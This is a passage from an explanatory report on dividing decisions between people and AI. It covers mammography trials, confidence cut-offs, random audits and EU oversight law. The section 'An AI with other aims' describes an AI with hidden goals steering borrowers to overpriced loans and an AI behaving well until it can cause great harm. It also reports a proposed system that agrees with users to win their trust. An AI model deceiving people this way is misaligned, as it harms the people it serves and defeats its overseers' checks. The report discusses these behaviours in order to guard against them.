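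The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which narrowly ruled out the 20% increase the researchers were testing for. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

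The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more. Radiologists using the AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early, but some of these might never have caused any harm. Later rounds of screening could help show how many.

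In a Spanish trial, AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this procedure with standard double reading on the same 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls also rose by 14.8%, more than the limit the researchers had set.

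Because the trial used both procedures on every woman, it could identify cancers that only one of them found. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI procedure found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 24 that standard reading found. In 11 of those 24 cases, the AI had cleared the mammogram as low risk and no radiologist read it as part of the AI procedure. In the other 13, radiologists read the mammogram with AI support and still missed the cancer.

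### Fact-checking shared by confidence

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested a confidence cut-off on a task where the AI was clearly better than people overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and online workers judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable judgments that agreed with the most common one.

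People judged the 280 sentences for which this confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI judged the rest. The human answer for each sentence was the most common one among several workers.

| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People shown evidence the AI had found | 84.5% | 91.3% |

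People judging all 1,918 sentences without help were right about only 80.6%. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI still produced synergy, because the AI's confidence could be used to identify a group on which people were more accurate. The gain was small because this group made up only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which levels worked best on these sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller. But a range of other cut-offs also gave better results than the AI alone.

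Agarwal and colleagues used one experiment to choose cut-offs for dividing statements between GPT-4o and people, then tested them in a second. GPT-4o would decide the statements to which it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, because people had done worse than it on those in the first experiment. People would judge the rest, about 45% of the statements. In the second experiment, each of 2,000 new participants judged statements under five different arrangements.

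| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of only three possible probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

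Both kinds of assignment beat GPT-4o alone (73.3%), but people who saw its probability for every statement did not. Assignment also cut the average human time per statement by more than half, from 45 seconds to 20 when people saw the AI's probability and 16 when they didn't.

With a better AI, people would have fewer statements to judge and would improve accuracy less. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, people should judge only 13.9% of the statements. This would raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, because people are only slightly better than the AI on most of these statements. These estimates, like the others for this model, are based on how people responded to GPT-4o.

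### Should people see the AI's answer?

In their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave people only the statements on which the AI was unsure, so the AI's probability for these statements contained little information. Showing people this probability made no significant difference. Hiding it would have been a mistake if people had judged every statement, because accuracy was more than three points lower without it.

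Jain and colleagues found that the AI's evidence can be useful even when its verdict isn't. They showed separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output, including search results, quotations from websites, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. On the 280 uncertain sentences, only the combination of search results and quotations significantly improved individual workers' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

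Workers who saw this evidence but not the AI's verdict were more accurate than without help when the verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but lowered it significantly when the AI was wrong. An AI that hands a case to a person because it is unsure should therefore probably provide its evidence but not its verdict.

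The benefit of the evidence may be smaller than the two-point increase in the table. The workers who saw the evidence took part later than those who judged without help, and many had practised in the meantime. In a third round, unaided workers judging all the sentences were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first. By then, showing workers the evidence made no significant difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them worse. A display that helps new staff may need to change once they have learned the job.

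### Who should make the assignment?

Either the AI or the person can decide which cases to hand to the other. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter, 2022) compared the two arrangements in an image-classification experiment. When the AI passed the images it was unsure about to people, the combined system did better than the AI alone. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they gained little. They were willing to use it, but they misjudged which images they could classify correctly themselves, so they kept some they should have passed on.

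The trivia players who could mute their AI teammates did better. Gor and colleagues compared their choices with those of a hypothetical player who knew in advance how every question would go. Players muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time, often after wrong answers had already lost them points. Even so, the eight teams that benefited from muting got 79% of the possible gain.

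The players had an easier decision. After each question, they saw whether the AI's answer was correct, so they could base their choice on its recent record. The people classifying images had to judge their own chance of being right on each image. So if people regularly see an AI's results, they may be good at deciding which kinds of work to give it, but worse at sorting individual cases.

### Cases for both

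When only one member decides a case, the other's information about it goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of an AI that uses a patient's vital signs and a doctor who has heard the patient's medical history. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain infection. From the vital signs alone, the AI estimates a 40% chance that one patient has it, and from the history alone, the doctor also estimates 40%. Either one, deciding alone, would conclude that the patient is probably not infected. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of infection by six, so if the two are independent, together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, a chance of 80%.

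When a doctor knows a patient's history and the AI doesn't, the case should go to both. The doctor could look at the AI's estimate, or enter the history into the AI and let it weigh everything. The second option avoids the problem that people weigh an AI's evidence badly, but it works only if the doctor can put what they know into a form the AI can use.

In the fact-checking experiment, combining the AI's and people's judgments would have added little accuracy over assigning each statement to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical rule using both the AI's probability and people's own ratings for every statement could reach 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for assignment. Clinicians who can see the patient may have more to add than people searching the web for facts about Wikipedia entries.

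Amin and colleagues propose handling cases that go to both differently, by switching between two AI models. The system shows people advice from a model trained to agree with them when they are likely to feel confident, and from a model trained to be right when they are likely to be unsure. The agreement is meant to build trust, so that people will also trust the advice they need.

In simulations, this raised accuracy by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI. But the simulated people never changed an answer they felt confident about, so agreeing with them did not lower accuracy. Real people sometimes correct a confident mistake when an AI contradicts them, and this system would not contradict them. People might also lose trust in it altogether if they found out that it was designed to agree with them.

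Some work doesn't divide into separate cases or steps. A doctor's next question depends on the patient's last answer, and a change to one clause of a contract can alter the meaning of another. If an AI selects the documents for a lawsuit and a lawyer writes the advice, the lawyer can't consider a document that the AI left out. Handing work over can also take more time than the AI saves.

### What can go wrong

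A confidence cut-off fails if the AI is confident about the cases it gets wrong. In the example with 70 easy and 30 hard cases, suppose the AI is confident about ten of the hard ones but gets only two of them right. It gets 16 of the other 20 right, so its accuracy on hard cases is still 60%. The AI now keeps 80 cases and gets 68.5 right, while the person gets 15 of the remaining 20 right. The total is 83.5, compared with 84.5 for the AI alone, because the AI passed on 20 cases where it was more accurate than the person and kept the ten where it was least accurate.

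The same average accuracies can therefore lead to a gain or a loss, depending on whether the AI's confidence is lower on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. An organisation has to check this on its own cases before it relies on a confidence cut-off. Jain and colleagues checked this and found that their AI's accuracy rose steadily with its confidence.

The mix of cases can also change after the check. Suppose the share of hard cases rises from 30% to 50%, perhaps because a hospital starts treating sicker patients. If the AI classifies all of them as hard, the total falls to 85 right answers and the person has two thirds more work. If it classifies the 20 additional hard cases as easy, the total falls to 82 and the person's workload stays the same. The second outcome is more dangerous because nobody at work would notice the change.

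People's accuracy also changes, as it did when the DeepMind workers improved. A cut-off chosen for beginners will give them too few cases once they have become more accurate, and one chosen for rested staff may give them too many at the end of a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies this problem.

Giving the easy cases to the AI may change how well people work, because they are left with only the hard ones. If an easy case takes two minutes and a hard one ten, giving the AI the easy 70% saves only 32% of the person's time. Someone who used to recover during the easy cases may get tired and make more mistakes. If their accuracy on the hard cases fell from 75% to 60%, the assignment would be no better than the AI alone. The formula behind learning to defer would not predict this drop, because it uses records from people who handled every kind of case.

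When targets are rare, giving people the harder cases could also make them more accurate. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancers are common among the images they read. In earlier studies of the AI used in the MASAI trial, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were in mammograms with a score of 10, according to Lång and colleagues. At the trial's detection rate, about one in 18 of these mammograms would show a cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest. The radiologists knew the scores, so they may have searched the high-risk mammograms more carefully and the others, each of which only one radiologist read, less carefully.

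### Random audits of the AI's share

Errors in cases that the AI decides alone stay hidden unless someone checks those cases too. Reviewing only the cases it passes on won't reveal them, since those are the ones it was unsure about. The Spanish researchers knew about the 11 cancers only because radiologists had also read the mammograms that the AI cleared. A clinic that used the AI procedure alone would have learned about such cancers much later, when the women fell ill or came back for another screening.

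An organisation can find some of these errors by picking a random sample of the AI's cases and having a person judge them without seeing the AI's answers. The sample has to be random, because staff who choose what to check will tend to pick cases that look suspicious and miss the confident mistakes. If the AI is wrong in a share p of its cases, and the auditor recognises a share r of its errors, then the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error is about

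n = 3 ÷ (p × r)

| AI's error rate | Audits needed if the auditor recognises every error | Audits needed if the auditor recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

If an auditor who makes no mistakes checks 299 cases and finds no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the AI is wrong less than 1% of the time. Measuring an error rate takes more audits than detecting that errors occur. An organisation needs roughly 460 audits to estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points.

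Audits are a poor way to find very rare errors. If the Spanish AI cleared about 20,000 mammograms, as the fall in workload suggests, its 11 known misses amount to a rate of about 0.055%. A clinic would have to reread some 5,400 of the cleared mammograms for a 95% chance of finding even one miss. It would do better to compare its results with a cancer registry, as the Swedish researchers did, although that takes years.

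The audits also have to accumulate quickly, because a sudden fault could do a great deal of harm before enough cases are checked. If an AI decides 1,000 cases a week and the organisation audits 1% of them, collecting 300 audits takes 30 weeks. To be 95% sure of finding at least one error within a week when the error rate reaches 5%, the organisation has to audit about 6% of the cases. In the original example, auditing 6% of the easy cases would add about four cases to the person's 30.

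An organisation can audit some kinds of case more often than others, such as those just above the cut-off or those where an error would do the most harm. It then has to weight the results to account for the different audit rates. Suppose it audits 10% of the cases near the cut-off and finds four errors, and audits 1% of the rest and finds two. The estimated totals are 40 errors near the cut-off and 200 elsewhere, even though the auditors found more near the cut-off.

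When the auditor and the AI disagree, the auditor may be wrong. On the easy cases in the example, the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 82%. If these are yes-or-no questions and the errors are unrelated, the two will disagree on about 21 of 100 audited cases, and the person will be wrong in about 17 of them. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would put the AI's error rate at about 21%, roughly four times the true rate of 5%. The organisation needs a second expert, or a later outcome such as a biopsy, to settle the disagreements.

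Even carefully prepared official answers can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently misjudged and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

Audits also show how well the person does on cases they would otherwise never see, which an organisation needs to know to move the cut-off. In the example, the AI should keep the easy cases while it gets more than 82% of them right. If its accuracy falls below that, these cases should go back to the person, provided the person has time for them.

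## If the AI alone scores higher, why keep a person in the decision?

If an AI is more accurate than people on every kind of case, assigning each case to whichever is more accurate leaves the person nothing to decide. Keeping the person anyway can greatly reduce accuracy. In the kidney trial, clinicians who used GPT-5 and made the final diagnosis themselves got about 20 fewer cases right per 100 than GPT-5 alone. Anyone who wants to keep the clinician needs a reason that outweighs those lost diagnoses, or a reason to think the trial measured the wrong thing.

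The answer also depends on what the person does. A person can review every case before the decision takes effect, audit a sample afterwards, hear appeals, or monitor the system with the power to stop it. Reviewing 10,000 decisions at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, while auditing 300 of them at half an hour each takes 150. Reviewing every case also gives people the most chances to replace right answers with wrong ones. A good reason to involve people may therefore not justify having them review every case.

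### Values and context

A test score measures only how often the AI answers the test's questions correctly. A model may diagnose kidney failure correctly, but whether an 85-year-old should start dialysis depends on how she weighs a longer life against many hours a week on a machine. Somebody has to settle that with each patient. This justifies involving a person in every choice of treatment, but it doesn't require a doctor to make the diagnosis.

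Other value judgments are the same for everyone, such as how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found. People can settle these once, when they set the system's threshold. Reviewers who applied their own views case by case would treat similar patients differently.

A person may also know something about a case that the AI doesn't. If such facts are common, and as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example, they justify having a person review each case. If the person can enter the facts into the system, the AI can take them into account itself.

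Sometimes the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its AI predicts who will be arrested again. If police patrol some districts more heavily, people there will get higher risk scores than their conduct warrants, and the AI will still look accurate against arrest records. A judge who sees one defendant at a time can't detect this, but auditors who compare districts might. The remedy is to change or withdraw the system.

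### Rare disasters

Average accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Nineteen are ordinary, but one does as much harm as 500 ordinary errors. A person judging the same cases makes 50 errors, all ordinary. The AI is more accurate (98% against 95%) but does about ten times as much harm (equivalent to 519 ordinary errors against 50).

In this example, the person should decide rather than the AI. Having the person review the AI's decisions is much less safe, because reviewers often miss rare failures. If the reviewer stopped 13.6% of disasters, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the average harm would fall only from 519 to 451. A limit on what the AI can do, such as a maximum payment, might prevent more. Being able to stop the system helps if harm builds up over many cases, but it comes too late for a single irreversible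 act. Requiring a person to approve each irreversible act is justified if tests show that the people approving them catch enough of the dangerous ones.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that a system trained on a population can't provide the certainty needed for a decision about one patient, so clinical judgment must supply what is missing. Their example is a program that detects 95% of pneumonias and correctly clears 90% of patients without one. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a positive result has a 51% chance of having it, and the result doesn't show whether this particular patient does. But a doctor can't tell either without further evidence, and doctors also learn from earlier patients.

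Toma and Yusupov make a stronger point about unusual patients. They cite programs trained on X-rays from mixed age groups that failed on children's wrists, where growth plates make the bones look different. They suggest using a second program to flag patients unlike those in the training data. People could then handle the flagged cases, which would be much less work than reviewing every case.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

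When a decision harms someone, they can reasonably ask who is responsible, and an AI can't pay compensation or lose a licence. A person who signs off every decision can, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that person can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator takes the blame for a crash, which protects the technology's reputation.

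One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that they were the ones blamed when designers and managers had shaped what they could see and do.

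Her opening example, from 2018, is less clear-cut. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash, so she did have some control. But they criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a car that rarely needs help.

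The need for someone to answer for the outcome doesn't justify having a person review every case. The organisation that chose the system can take responsibility, since it can also change or withdraw the system. If reviewers are to answer for individual decisions, they need enough time, information and authority to change those decisions.

### A human hearing

Someone who loses a benefit or a job may be owed a hearing by a person who can understand their situation and change the result. Many people see such a hearing as a form of respect that a more accurate decision can't replace. But a respectful hearing does little for a claimant if the person wrongly refuses a claim the AI would have approved.

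Appeals avoid much of this conflict, because the AI decides first and only people who object get a hearing. When waiting for an appeal would do serious harm, as when a court sends someone to prison or takes away a child, the hearing should come before the decision.

Appeals still miss many errors. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 claims. If 100 of those 500 claimants appeal and 80 win, 420 wrong refusals remain. People who wrongly receive a benefit don't appeal. An agency needs audits to find the remaining errors.

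### An AI with other aims

Besides making accidental errors, an AI may work towards something its users don't want, because its maker designed it to or because training had unintended results. A high test score is then weaker evidence of how well the AI will do in use, since it might behave differently there than in tests.

Reviewing each case gives limited protection against hidden bias, since most participants in the experiment with secretly biased advisers still called them helpful. If a bank's assistant steers 2% of borrowers towards an overpriced loan and gives a plausible reason each time, every case may look fine on its own. An audit that compares many borrowers could reveal the pattern, as long as the assistant can't tell which cases people will check.

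Audits of past cases would not detect an AI that behaved well until it had a chance to do great harm. To guard against this, people need to limit what the AI can do, approve irreversible actions and be able to stop it. Stopping it is realistic only if the organisation can manage without it, so some staff need to keep the skills to do the work.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply these systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

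Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that fits the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to review each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both. The second check helps much less when the same resemblance fools both people.

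None of these duties applies yet. After a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it is hard to enforce. For instance, a provider could warn about the bias in its manual while an employer gives staff 30 seconds per case. The trial with physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

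Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article therefore requires human involvement by default, but sometimes allows a fully automated decision that the person can appeal.

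The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited one way of doing this when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

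The European Commission has proposed a change to Article 22 that would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. An early compromise draft among member states dropped the change, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

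### Do oversight rules legitimise faulty systems?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people can't do the oversight the policies assign to them. Second, the policies create a false sense of security that legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms. When such an algorithm fails, blame shifts from the agency and developer to the person operating it, much as Elish describes.

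In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a company's secret risk score when sentencing, as long as they received written warnings about its limits and the score did not determine the sentence. The judges' discretion helped legitimize the use of the score, although the court had no test of how well judges could correct the score's errors.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For example, an agency that planned to rely on caseworkers to catch wrongful refusals could first test how many they catch in a set of known errors.

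Green's first claim is too strong if it means that oversight never works, since even Skitka's students rejected about a third of the wrong instructions. But the claim is a good reason to test oversight before relying on it. The second claim is harder to establish, because we rarely know whether an agency would have rejected an algorithm if it couldn't have promised human oversight.

The burden of proof should also apply to the process the algorithm would replace. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of claims and an AI would wrongly refuse 5%. If an agency handles 100,000 claims a year, each year it delays switching to the AI results in 3,000 more wrongful refusals.

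Defenders of oversight rules can accept much of Green's argument and still want the rules. Without them, an employer could buy a system that its staff can't override or stop. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so it doesn't replace the need for a sound system. The article also requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", so proof that they can't should count against the system.

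How well this defence works depends on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of options, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can show that a system has a stop button, but not whether anyone would press it in time. If regulators choose checklists because they are cheap, the rules could create the false security that Green describes.

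### A pair's record as evidence

Patients and defendants usually can't check a decision, so they need some other reason to accept it. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) bases its answer on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The paper treats a person and an AI working under a fixed procedure as one such process. A patient is justified in accepting the pair's diagnosis if the process is reliable for that kind of diagnosis.

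A record of synergy is evidence that a pair is reliable, because it suggests that the person and the AI correct each other's mistakes. But a pair can have synergy and still be too inaccurate to rely on, as when it is right 40% of the time and its members alone are right 30% and 35% of the time. A pair can also be reliable without synergy. A person who always accepts a perfect AI's answers forms a reliable pair with it, though the pair can't do better than the AI alone.

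Ferrario and colleagues therefore also want to know how stable the pair's performance is and whether it differs between groups of people. They want evidence that the task and the tests meet the field's standards, and that the institution trains its staff, monitors errors and controls software updates.

In one of their examples, a student called Jack does his mathematics homework with an unreliable chatbot. He compares its steps with his textbook, and he and the chatbot often correct each other. A classmate who asks Jack for help has some reason to trust the result, but would have more if someone had tested the chatbot on mathematics. In another example, a forensic examiner and a voice-comparison program nearly always agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly, while each extra check delays court cases. The examiner's laboratory is reliable mainly because it uses the program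 only on suitable recordings and has colleagues review the work, so it has little reason to pursue more synergy.

To decide whether synergy is worth its cost, Ferrario and colleagues propose

net gain = (better member's error − pair's error) − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest reduction in error an institution requires for each unit of cost. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI alone makes 100 errors, the person alone 150 and the pair 80. Working together takes five extra minutes per case, or 5,000 minutes to prevent 20 errors. If the institution will spend at most 120 minutes to prevent one error, λ is 1 ÷ 120 and the net gain is about −22 errors, so it should let the AI work alone. If it will spend up to 600 minutes, the net gain is about +12 errors.

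Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to legally require synergy, because organisations would then aim to meet a relative, yes-or-no standard and might neglect everything else that makes a process reliable. They recommend that regulators instead require monitoring, incident reports and new tests after updates.

This account explains what evidence people should ask for, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping a person in the decision. If an AI alone has a better record than a person and an AI working together, and the institution monitors both equally well, a patient has more reason to accept the AI's diagnosis than the pair's.

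It is also unclear how narrowly to define the process, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. A clinic's human-AI pair may have an excellent record on 10,000 wrist X-rays, of which only 40 show young children. Those 40 cases are too few to show much about how well the pair reads a four-year-old's wrist, even though the whole record seems to justify accepting its reading. An update to the AI raises the same problem, because the clinic must decide whether the old record still counts.
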